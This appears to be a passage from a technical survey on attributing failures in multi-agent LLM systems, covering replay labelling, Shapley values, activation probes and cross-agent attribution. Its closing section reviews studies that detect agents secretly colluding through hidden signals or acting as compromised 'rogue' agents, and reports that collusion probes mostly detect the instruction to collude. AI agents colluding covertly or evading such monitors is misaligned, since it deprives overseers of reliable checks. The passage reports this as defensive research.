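*AgenTracer*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses replay to produce training labels, so that a smaller model can later attribute failures without rerunning anything. The researchers collected runs from six multi-agent systems on programming, maths and general assistant tasks. For each failed run, DeepSeek-R1 corrected one step at a time, starting from the beginning, and the system continued from each correction. The researchers labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the cause of the failure.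 They also created failed runs by inserting mistakes into successful ones.

The combined dataset, TracerTraj, has more than 2,000 labelled failures. The researchers used it to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with half the reward for naming the right agent and half for naming a step close to the right one. The model received the full step reward for an exact match, about 61% of it for a step one place away, and about 14% for a step two places away.

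The labels are probably biased towards early steps. DeepSeek-R1 saw the correct answer when it wrote its corrections. The researchers told it not to reveal the full solution, but even a hint could make a replay succeed when the original step was harmless. In the published procedure, one successful replay is enough to assign the label. If each harmless step before the real mistake had a 5% chance of being followed by a lucky success, ten such steps would produce a false label about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

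Training made the small model much better at naming the step that caused the failure. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, its accuracy rose from 5.6% to 37.3% on the short Who&When logs and from 3.5% to 20.7% on the long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest competitor overall, scored 38.8% on the short logs and 19.0% on the long ones, where the trained model's lead is only one log out of 58.

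Its advantage was clearer on TracerTraj's own test set, where it scored 57.6% on maths tasks against Claude's 46.0%, but the labels in that set came from the same procedure as the model's training data. Newer judge models such as Claude Opus 5 have scored higher than either model on the parts of Who&When that Zheng and colleagues used.

The researchers also gave the trained model's explanations to three multi-agent systems before the systems retried their tasks, and report gains of 4.8% to 14.2%. Two general self-criticism methods using GPT-4.1 did worse, and one of them sometimes lowered performance. *AgenTracer* is therefore useful for improving later attempts, though a general warning can help a system even if the explanation blames the wrong step.

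### Imagining the replay instead

Replaying runs takes a lot of compute, so several methods use a language model to predict what a correction would have done, without rerunning the agents. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model reads the whole log and, in a single response, guesses why an agent acted as it did, proposes a better action, and predicts the next three to five turns. If the predicted run succeeds, the method counts the corrected step as decisive.

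With this prompt, step accuracy on the short Who&When logs rose from 16.7% to 47.5%. Most of the gain depended on numbering the steps, and without the numbers accuracy was 17.8%. Ma and colleagues used no causal instructions and found that numbering the steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 15.3% to 40.5%. The imagined continuation also seemed to help, since removing it lowered accuracy by 7 points on the short logs and 12 on the long ones. Weng and colleagues say an AI system did about 95% of the work on their paper and advise readers to treat the findings with caution.

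*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first turns the log into a map of which agents and steps depended on which others. A language model divides the task into parts and writes criteria for completing each one. It works backwards from the failure, looking for parts that did not meet their criteria and then for the agents and steps responsible. It excludes mistakes that later steps corrected.

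*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar map to follow how a mistake spreads. In the ticket log, the search agent passes the £12 to the calculator, and it then reaches the checker as part of the £41. The method would treat the calculator as a carrier because it did not introduce the wrong price. The method also looks separately for loops in which agents repeat an unsuccessful action, then has a model judge up to four candidate steps. The researchers state that this last check is a model's assessment and involves no replay.

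The table compares step accuracy on Who&When. FAMAS, an earlier method that reruns the task repeatedly and compares the runs statistically, had access to the correct answer. The methods also use different language models, so small gaps in accuracy mean little.

| Method | Reruns the agents? | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgenTracer* | Only to label training data | 37.3% | 20.7% |
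| Weng and colleagues | No | 47.5% | 29.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | No | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| FAMAS | Yes | 23.8% | 41.4% |

FAMAS was the best of these methods on the long logs, but on the short logs it was the worst of those without a trained attributor. It used about 432,000 tokens per long log, compared with 55,000 for Wang and colleagues' method, which scored 29.3% on those logs even when given the correct answer. The extra tokens may be worthwhile for a long, important failure, but there is no similar reason to use FAMAS on the short logs.

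The scores measure agreement with experts who also had to imagine the corrected run. They don't show that the proposed corrections would work. A model might reasonably predict that an agent told to go to the bottom of an article would do so, but DoVer's replay showed that the agent had no tool for this.

Two other methods have the same limit. *AgentTrace* ranks possible causes by their positions and connections in a causal graph, without using a language model for the diagnosis. In *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), a model reads an agent's log backwards from a user's complaint to find the faulty source, such as an outdated document or a bad tool description. A second model then opens the sources and recommends a change.

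On 60 artificial failures, TRACE found the right point in the log 72.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also report "fix effectiveness" of 82%, but they counted a fix as effective if the recommendation named the expected file and kind of change, without applying the change and rerunning the agent.

### When two faults are each enough

Correcting one step at a time doesn't identify either fault when a run contains two and each alone would make the result wrong. This was the case in the earlier log without a checker, where the search agent's price was wrong and the calculator left out the booking fee, giving £36. Even if both agents otherwise work perfectly, every replay that corrects only one step still gives a wrong answer, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that both steps were harmless. DoVer's measure of progress might help, but only if finding the right price counts as a milestone.

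The remedy is to correct both steps in the same replay. The investigator corrects the price, lets the run continue until the calculator acts, and then adds the fee if the calculator has left it out again. If 90% of these replays succeed, the two corrections together raise the success rate by 90 percentage points, although neither raises it alone.

Shapley values, a method from economics for dividing a joint gain, split the 90 points between the two steps. For step i among n suspects, the value is

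φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

v(S) is the success rate when the investigator corrects every step in the set S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out step i. The formula gives the average improvement from correcting step i over every order in which the investigator could make the corrections. Correcting either the price or the fee first adds nothing, and correcting the other one then adds 90 points, so each step's Shapley value is 45 points.

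The values also depend on which steps the investigator includes. Suppose there was a checker after all, and correcting it, either alone or with one of the other two faults, leads to success in 60% of replays, while correcting all three gives 90%. The checker's value is 40 points, and the other two get 25 each. The checker ranks highest because it could have caught either fault, even though it introduced neither. Someone who wanted to know where the errors began would still have to look at the search agent and the calculator.

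Shapley values can also correct double counting. Suppose a run fails only if the search agent reports the wrong price and the checker misses it. Correcting either error prevents the failure, so tests that correct one step at a time credit each step with the full effect. Shah tested this kind of failure in an artificial system where the correct shares were known. The method gave the two faulty steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step almost nothing, for a total close to the correct 0.91. He has not shown that it works as well on real failures, where the correct shares are unknown.

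*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also uses Shapley values to divide blame among agents. Shah describes it as working from static logs, so the shares of responsibility it assigns depend on estimated causes rather than new runs.

The number of replays rises quickly with the number of suspects. Exact Shapley values need a success rate for every combination of corrections. Three suspects give 8 combinations, or 160 replays at 20 per combination, while a log of 29 steps has more than 500 million combinations. Sampling 100 random orders of those 29 corrections would still take 58,000 replays, at 20 for each added correction. Shah's program limits the budget, which makes its estimates less precise.

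Testing only pairs of steps takes fewer replays, but a 29-step log has 406 pairs, which would still take 8,120 replays. A judge model could first narrow the log to four or five suspect steps. But if it left out either the wrong price or the missing fee, the run might still fail whichever of the remaining steps were corrected.

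## Using model internals to locate failures across agents

An investigator deciding which steps to replay needs a short list of suspect steps that includes the real fault. A judge model's written verdict can supply that list, but its activations while it reads the log might supply a better one. Any open model can read the log, even if the agents that wrote it were closed models. The investigator can also measure the agents' own internals as they act. This requires access to their neural networks, but only these measurements can show what happened inside the agent that sent the wrong message.

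### Probing and grafting in a judge model

Zheng and colleagues tested seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) as judges on the short and long logs of Who&When. They ran each log through each model and saved the activations at the last token of every step, at two points in each layer. For each point, they trained a linear probe on labelled logs to separate the decisive step from the others. On a new log, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score.

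The probes did better than three ways of prompting the same models: all at once, step by step, and a sequential prompt that asks for the agent first and then the step. From this, the paper concludes that the models hold information about the failure that their answers don't express, which it calls a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

They then tried to close the gap with a method called grafting. It starts by finding locator heads, which are attention heads that focus on the decisive step when the model is about to answer. Each head votes for the step that gets most of its attention, and its score is the share of training logs on which that vote is right. The method also finds writer heads, which contribute most to the logit of the step number that the model outputs, relative to the other step numbers. It keeps at most five heads of each kind. On a new log, the locator heads vote, and the program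 changes each writer head's output to favour the winning step number:

zᵢ ← zᵢ + β (‖z‖ / ‖vᵢ‖) vᵢ

Here zᵢ is the output of writer head i, vᵢ is the direction that most raises the logit of the winning number, ‖z‖ is the size of the layer's combined head output, and β sets the strength. The table gives the percentage of decisive steps found, using the best of the three prompts for each model. Its figures follow the paper's results table, which differs from the paper's text in two places.

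| Model | Prompt, short logs | Probe, short | Graft, short | Prompt, long logs | Probe, long | Graft, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 1B | 20.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
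| Gemma 1B | 14.3 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

Probing and grafting found the decisive step more often than the best prompt for every model on both kinds of log. With Qwen 7B on the short logs, the probe found it 47.62% of the time (consistent with 30 of 63 logs), compared with 14.29% (9 logs) for the best prompt. Some of the other gains were tiny, such as on the long logs, where grafting helped Qwen 7B find 3 of 28 decisive steps instead of 2. Grafting named the right agent less often than the best prompt in three of the 14 comparisons.

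### Testing "knows but won't say"

The comparison gives the probes an advantage because they were trained on labelled logs and the prompted models were not. Grafting needs no labels on a new log, but the researchers used labels to choose the locator heads. A fairer test would give the same labels to a method that doesn't use activations, for example by putting solved cases in the prompt or training a classifier on the text, but Zheng and colleagues report neither.

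The probes may have learned where in a log mistakes usually occur. In the short logs, the decisive step is on average the fourth of about nine (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*). Activations often carry information about position, so a probe could do fairly well by favouring steps around the fourth. An attention head that always focused on the fourth step might also qualify as a locator. The probes could also be using wording, since annotators may tend to blame certain agents or messages that mention an error.

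Zheng and colleagues report no controls for position or wording, and no shuffled-label control. They don't say how they chose which of the many probes to report for each model. If they picked the one that did best on the test logs, its score is inflated, especially on the long logs, where one log changes the score by 3.6 percentage points.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, who developed the SOAP method, ran some of the missing controls on the same benchmark, but with a different model (Qwen3.5-9B) and different test logs.

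| How the step is chosen | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Longest step | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| Random directions in the activations | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| Probe trained on labelled steps | 43.9% | 20.7% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

On the short logs, the probe did much better than picking the longest step, so it was using more than length, though it may still have been using position. On the long logs, it was barely better than that baseline. Zheng and colleagues' probes scored 17.9% to 28.6% on long logs, so simple cues could account for much of that result too.

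The random directions encode nothing about failures, yet a score based on them reached 33.3% on the short logs after the researchers tuned its settings on labelled logs. A simpler version that used neither this tuning nor the model's attention reached only 13.2%.

The prompts were also a weak baseline. When Qwen 7B was given a whole short log at once, it identified the decisive step 11.1% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. That could mean that its activations encoded the answer but its output didn't reflect it, or that they didn't encode the answer at all. With prompting alone, GPT-5.6 Terra did better on the short logs than any of the probes.

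Grafting changes the model's answer, but this may not make it stronger evidence. A strong enough push on the logits would make a model output any step number, right or wrong, so the graft's accuracy may mostly reflect the accuracy of the locator heads' vote. The researchers don't compare the graft's accuracy with that of the vote alone.

A trained probe can pick the labelled step more often than a small model's own answer does, but these results don't establish that the model had identified that step itself. Even a probe that passed every control would be limited to what the judge can infer from the log.

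### Passing blame back to earlier steps

In one Who&When log, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then tries for many steps to recover. A method that scores each step separately may pick one of the failed recovery attempts instead of step 12. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination and designed SOAP to correct for it.

SOAP starts with failed logs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. It calculates the main directions along which the judge's activations vary from step to step and selects a group of them. A step with unusually weak activations along these directions gets a high error score, S. SOAP then adds to each step's score according to the scores of the later steps that attend to it:

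S̃(i) = S(i) + γB(i)

B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by their attention to step i, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. In one log, S was highest for the orchestrator's final message, which only repeated the wrong answer. With the adjustment, the method instead chose the decisive step, four steps earlier.

The adjustment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short logs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the long ones. It is also sensitive to its settings, which the researchers chose using labelled logs. On the short logs, accuracy was 47.6% when the adjustment passed blame from each step to only one earlier step, and 40.2% when it passed blame to all earlier steps.

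SOAP uses the attention of the judge model, which has the whole log as input. That attention may connect step 9 to step 5 even if the agent that wrote step 9 never received step 5. To trace the actual connection between steps, an investigator has to examine the agents' own internals.

### Where attribution stops between agents

In the ticket log, the search agent reports the wrong price, £12. Attribution inside the calculator can trace the calculator's "12" to the search agent's message but no further, because that message is part of the calculator's input. Explaining why the search agent reported £12 requires examining that agent's own run.

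Gradients can't pass from the calculator back to the search agent, because the search agent's message was sampled as discrete tokens. A slight change in the search agent's activations usually leaves the message the same, and a larger one replaces a whole token, so the calculator's input jumps instead of changing smoothly. Within one agent's reasoning trace, later tokens can still attend to the activations behind earlier ones, but the calculator receives only the search agent's text.

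Some agents exchange activations directly instead of text. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) reports improvements of up to 27% over text messages, using less than a quarter of the compute. A gradient could in principle pass through such a link, but people and judge models would have no readable message to check.

Access is often a more immediate problem. The agents may run on models from different companies, which may keep their parameters and reasoning traces private. If only the calculator's model is open, an investigator can use internals to trace the error back only as far as the message the calculator received. The investigator could run the search agent's input through an open model, but that model might pick £12 for a different reason, or not pick it at all.

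Even with full access, attribution may find nothing wrong with an agent that passed on an error. The calculator used the price it was given, as it should have. A faithful map of its computation would show a strong link from the search agent's message to the total, and would look much the same if the price had been right. Attribution also can't score missing information. If the orchestrator never mentions that the customers are adults, the search agent's input contains no words about that to score.

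### Following an error from agent to agent

An investigator can still run attribution separately inside each agent and join the results. *Tokengeist* (2026) uses a similar procedure across the turns of a single agent's conversation. In its example, an agent promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The trace leads back to the agent's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's stated health reason and an insurance record the agent looked up.

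With full access to all the agents, the procedure for the ticket log would be:

1. Ask why the checker approved £41 instead of rejecting it. Attribution points to the calculator's message.
2. Ask why the calculator wrote "12". Attribution points to the search agent's report.
3. Ask why the search agent wrote "12" instead of "17". Attribution points to the child price on the theatre's page.
4. Compare the page with the report. The page lists the adult price correctly, so the error began with the search agent.

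The comparison at the end identifies the fault, and making it requires knowing how to read the price list. The chain also leaves out the checker's failure to open that list, although the checker would be responsible under Chen and colleagues' rule.

If each link in a chain has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, a chain of n links has a 0.9ⁿ chance of being right throughout, which is 73% for three links. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its symptom, with a range of two to eight. At 90% per hop, the whole chain would be right 59% of the time for five hops and 43% for eight.

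Following only the strongest link also assumes that the failure has one cause. In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. Following the two strongest links at each hop would be safer, but it could produce 32 paths over five hops.

An investigator can test whether one agent's message caused another's error by correcting the message and rerunning only the agent that received it. If the calculator outputs £56 when the message gives the adult price as £17, the original message was a cause of the wrong total. This takes less computation than rerunning the whole system, but it doesn't show what the checker would have done with the corrected total.

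*GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) implements such a chain. Inside each receiving agent, it uses gradients to measure how sensitive the output is to each incoming message. By default it keeps only the strongest link, then follows the links back from the final output. A language model then uses these chains and feedback on the errors to rewrite the agents' prompts.

They tested it on MultiWOZ, a benchmark of conversations about hotels, trains and other bookings. With Qwen-3-32B, the agents originally recorded all the user's requirements correctly in 28.9% of turns. One version raised this to 54.4%, above the 44.4% of a single agent. With Llama-3.3-70B, the same version raised the share from 24.3% to 28.6%, but the score for completing users' requests fell from 57% to 7%.

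Better prompts are only indirect evidence that the chains blamed the right agents, because the feedback included the correct answers, which could have improved the prompts even if the blame was wrong. Yang and colleagues do report that better attribution went with larger improvements. However, as of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of how often such a chain finds the agent responsible for an honest mistake. Qi and colleagues' survey groups failure-attribution methods under the headings data-driven, constraint-guided and causal inference, none of which refers to model internals.

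### Measuring agents while they act

Researchers have measured acting agents' internals throughout a run for other purposes, such as studying how agents persuade one another. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions over several rounds. When an agent changed its answer after reading the others' messages, they went back and made it answer before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, the agent already gave its new answer in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 22.3% when agents changed their answers after reconsidering alone. The difference was in the same direction for Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% against 35.4%) and Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% against 12.6%).

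An agent may therefore accept another agent's claim before writing its reasons for doing so. If the calculator explained why £12 was a sensible adult price, that explanation would be weak evidence of why it used the number.

Batra and colleagues also blocked attention to the other agents' messages. This removed essentially all of the messages' measured influence in Llama and Gemma, but left about a fifth of it in Qwen, where most layers carry information forward in a way that blocking attention can't interrupt. In such a model, a chain built only from attention could miss some of one agent's influence on another.

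Agents can also repeat a group's error while still representing their original view internally. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted colleagues unanimously gave a wrong answer, for example by placing the Sagrada Familia in Italy. In three of the four models tested, agents that gave in represented both their original premise and the premise behind the group's answer. This could help distinguish an agent that was misled from one that went along with the group, although a premise can be present in the activations without affecting the answer.

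Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tried to detect agents that secretly work together by running a probe on every agent in a group and combining the scores. They trained the probes on committee votes and tested them on a card game in which two players exchanged hidden signals. The best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, looked for agents that an attacker had compromised. They flagged activations that differed too much from the average for normal agents. Their detector had an F1 of 0.94 when agents took turns in fixed rounds and 0.93 when they acted at irregular times.

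Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that such detectors mostly detect the instruction to collude. They added agents that received the instruction but refused. Rose and colleagues' probe couldn't distinguish these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46), and a reimplementation of Xu and colleagues' detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders. A new probe trained to separate the two groups scored 1.00, but only 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' context.

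The agents' internals did contain some information about their decisions. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let them choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices had an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed.

Honest mistakes are likely to be harder to find this way. A search agent that misreads a price is doing its usual job, so its activations may look normal. Xu and colleagues also describe how malicious messages alter the activations of the agents that receive them, so an agent with unusual activations may not be the one that caused the failure.

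To test a detector for honest mistakes, researchers would need runs by open models in which they know where the error began. The agents in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders can't measure, and In and colleagues found that engineers often disagree about which steps to blame. Researchers would know where an error began if they inserted it themselves, but they would also need correct runs that look suspicious. For example, the search agent might report an unusually low adult price that is correct. If the detector flagged that report too, it would be reacting to the odd price rather than to a mistake.
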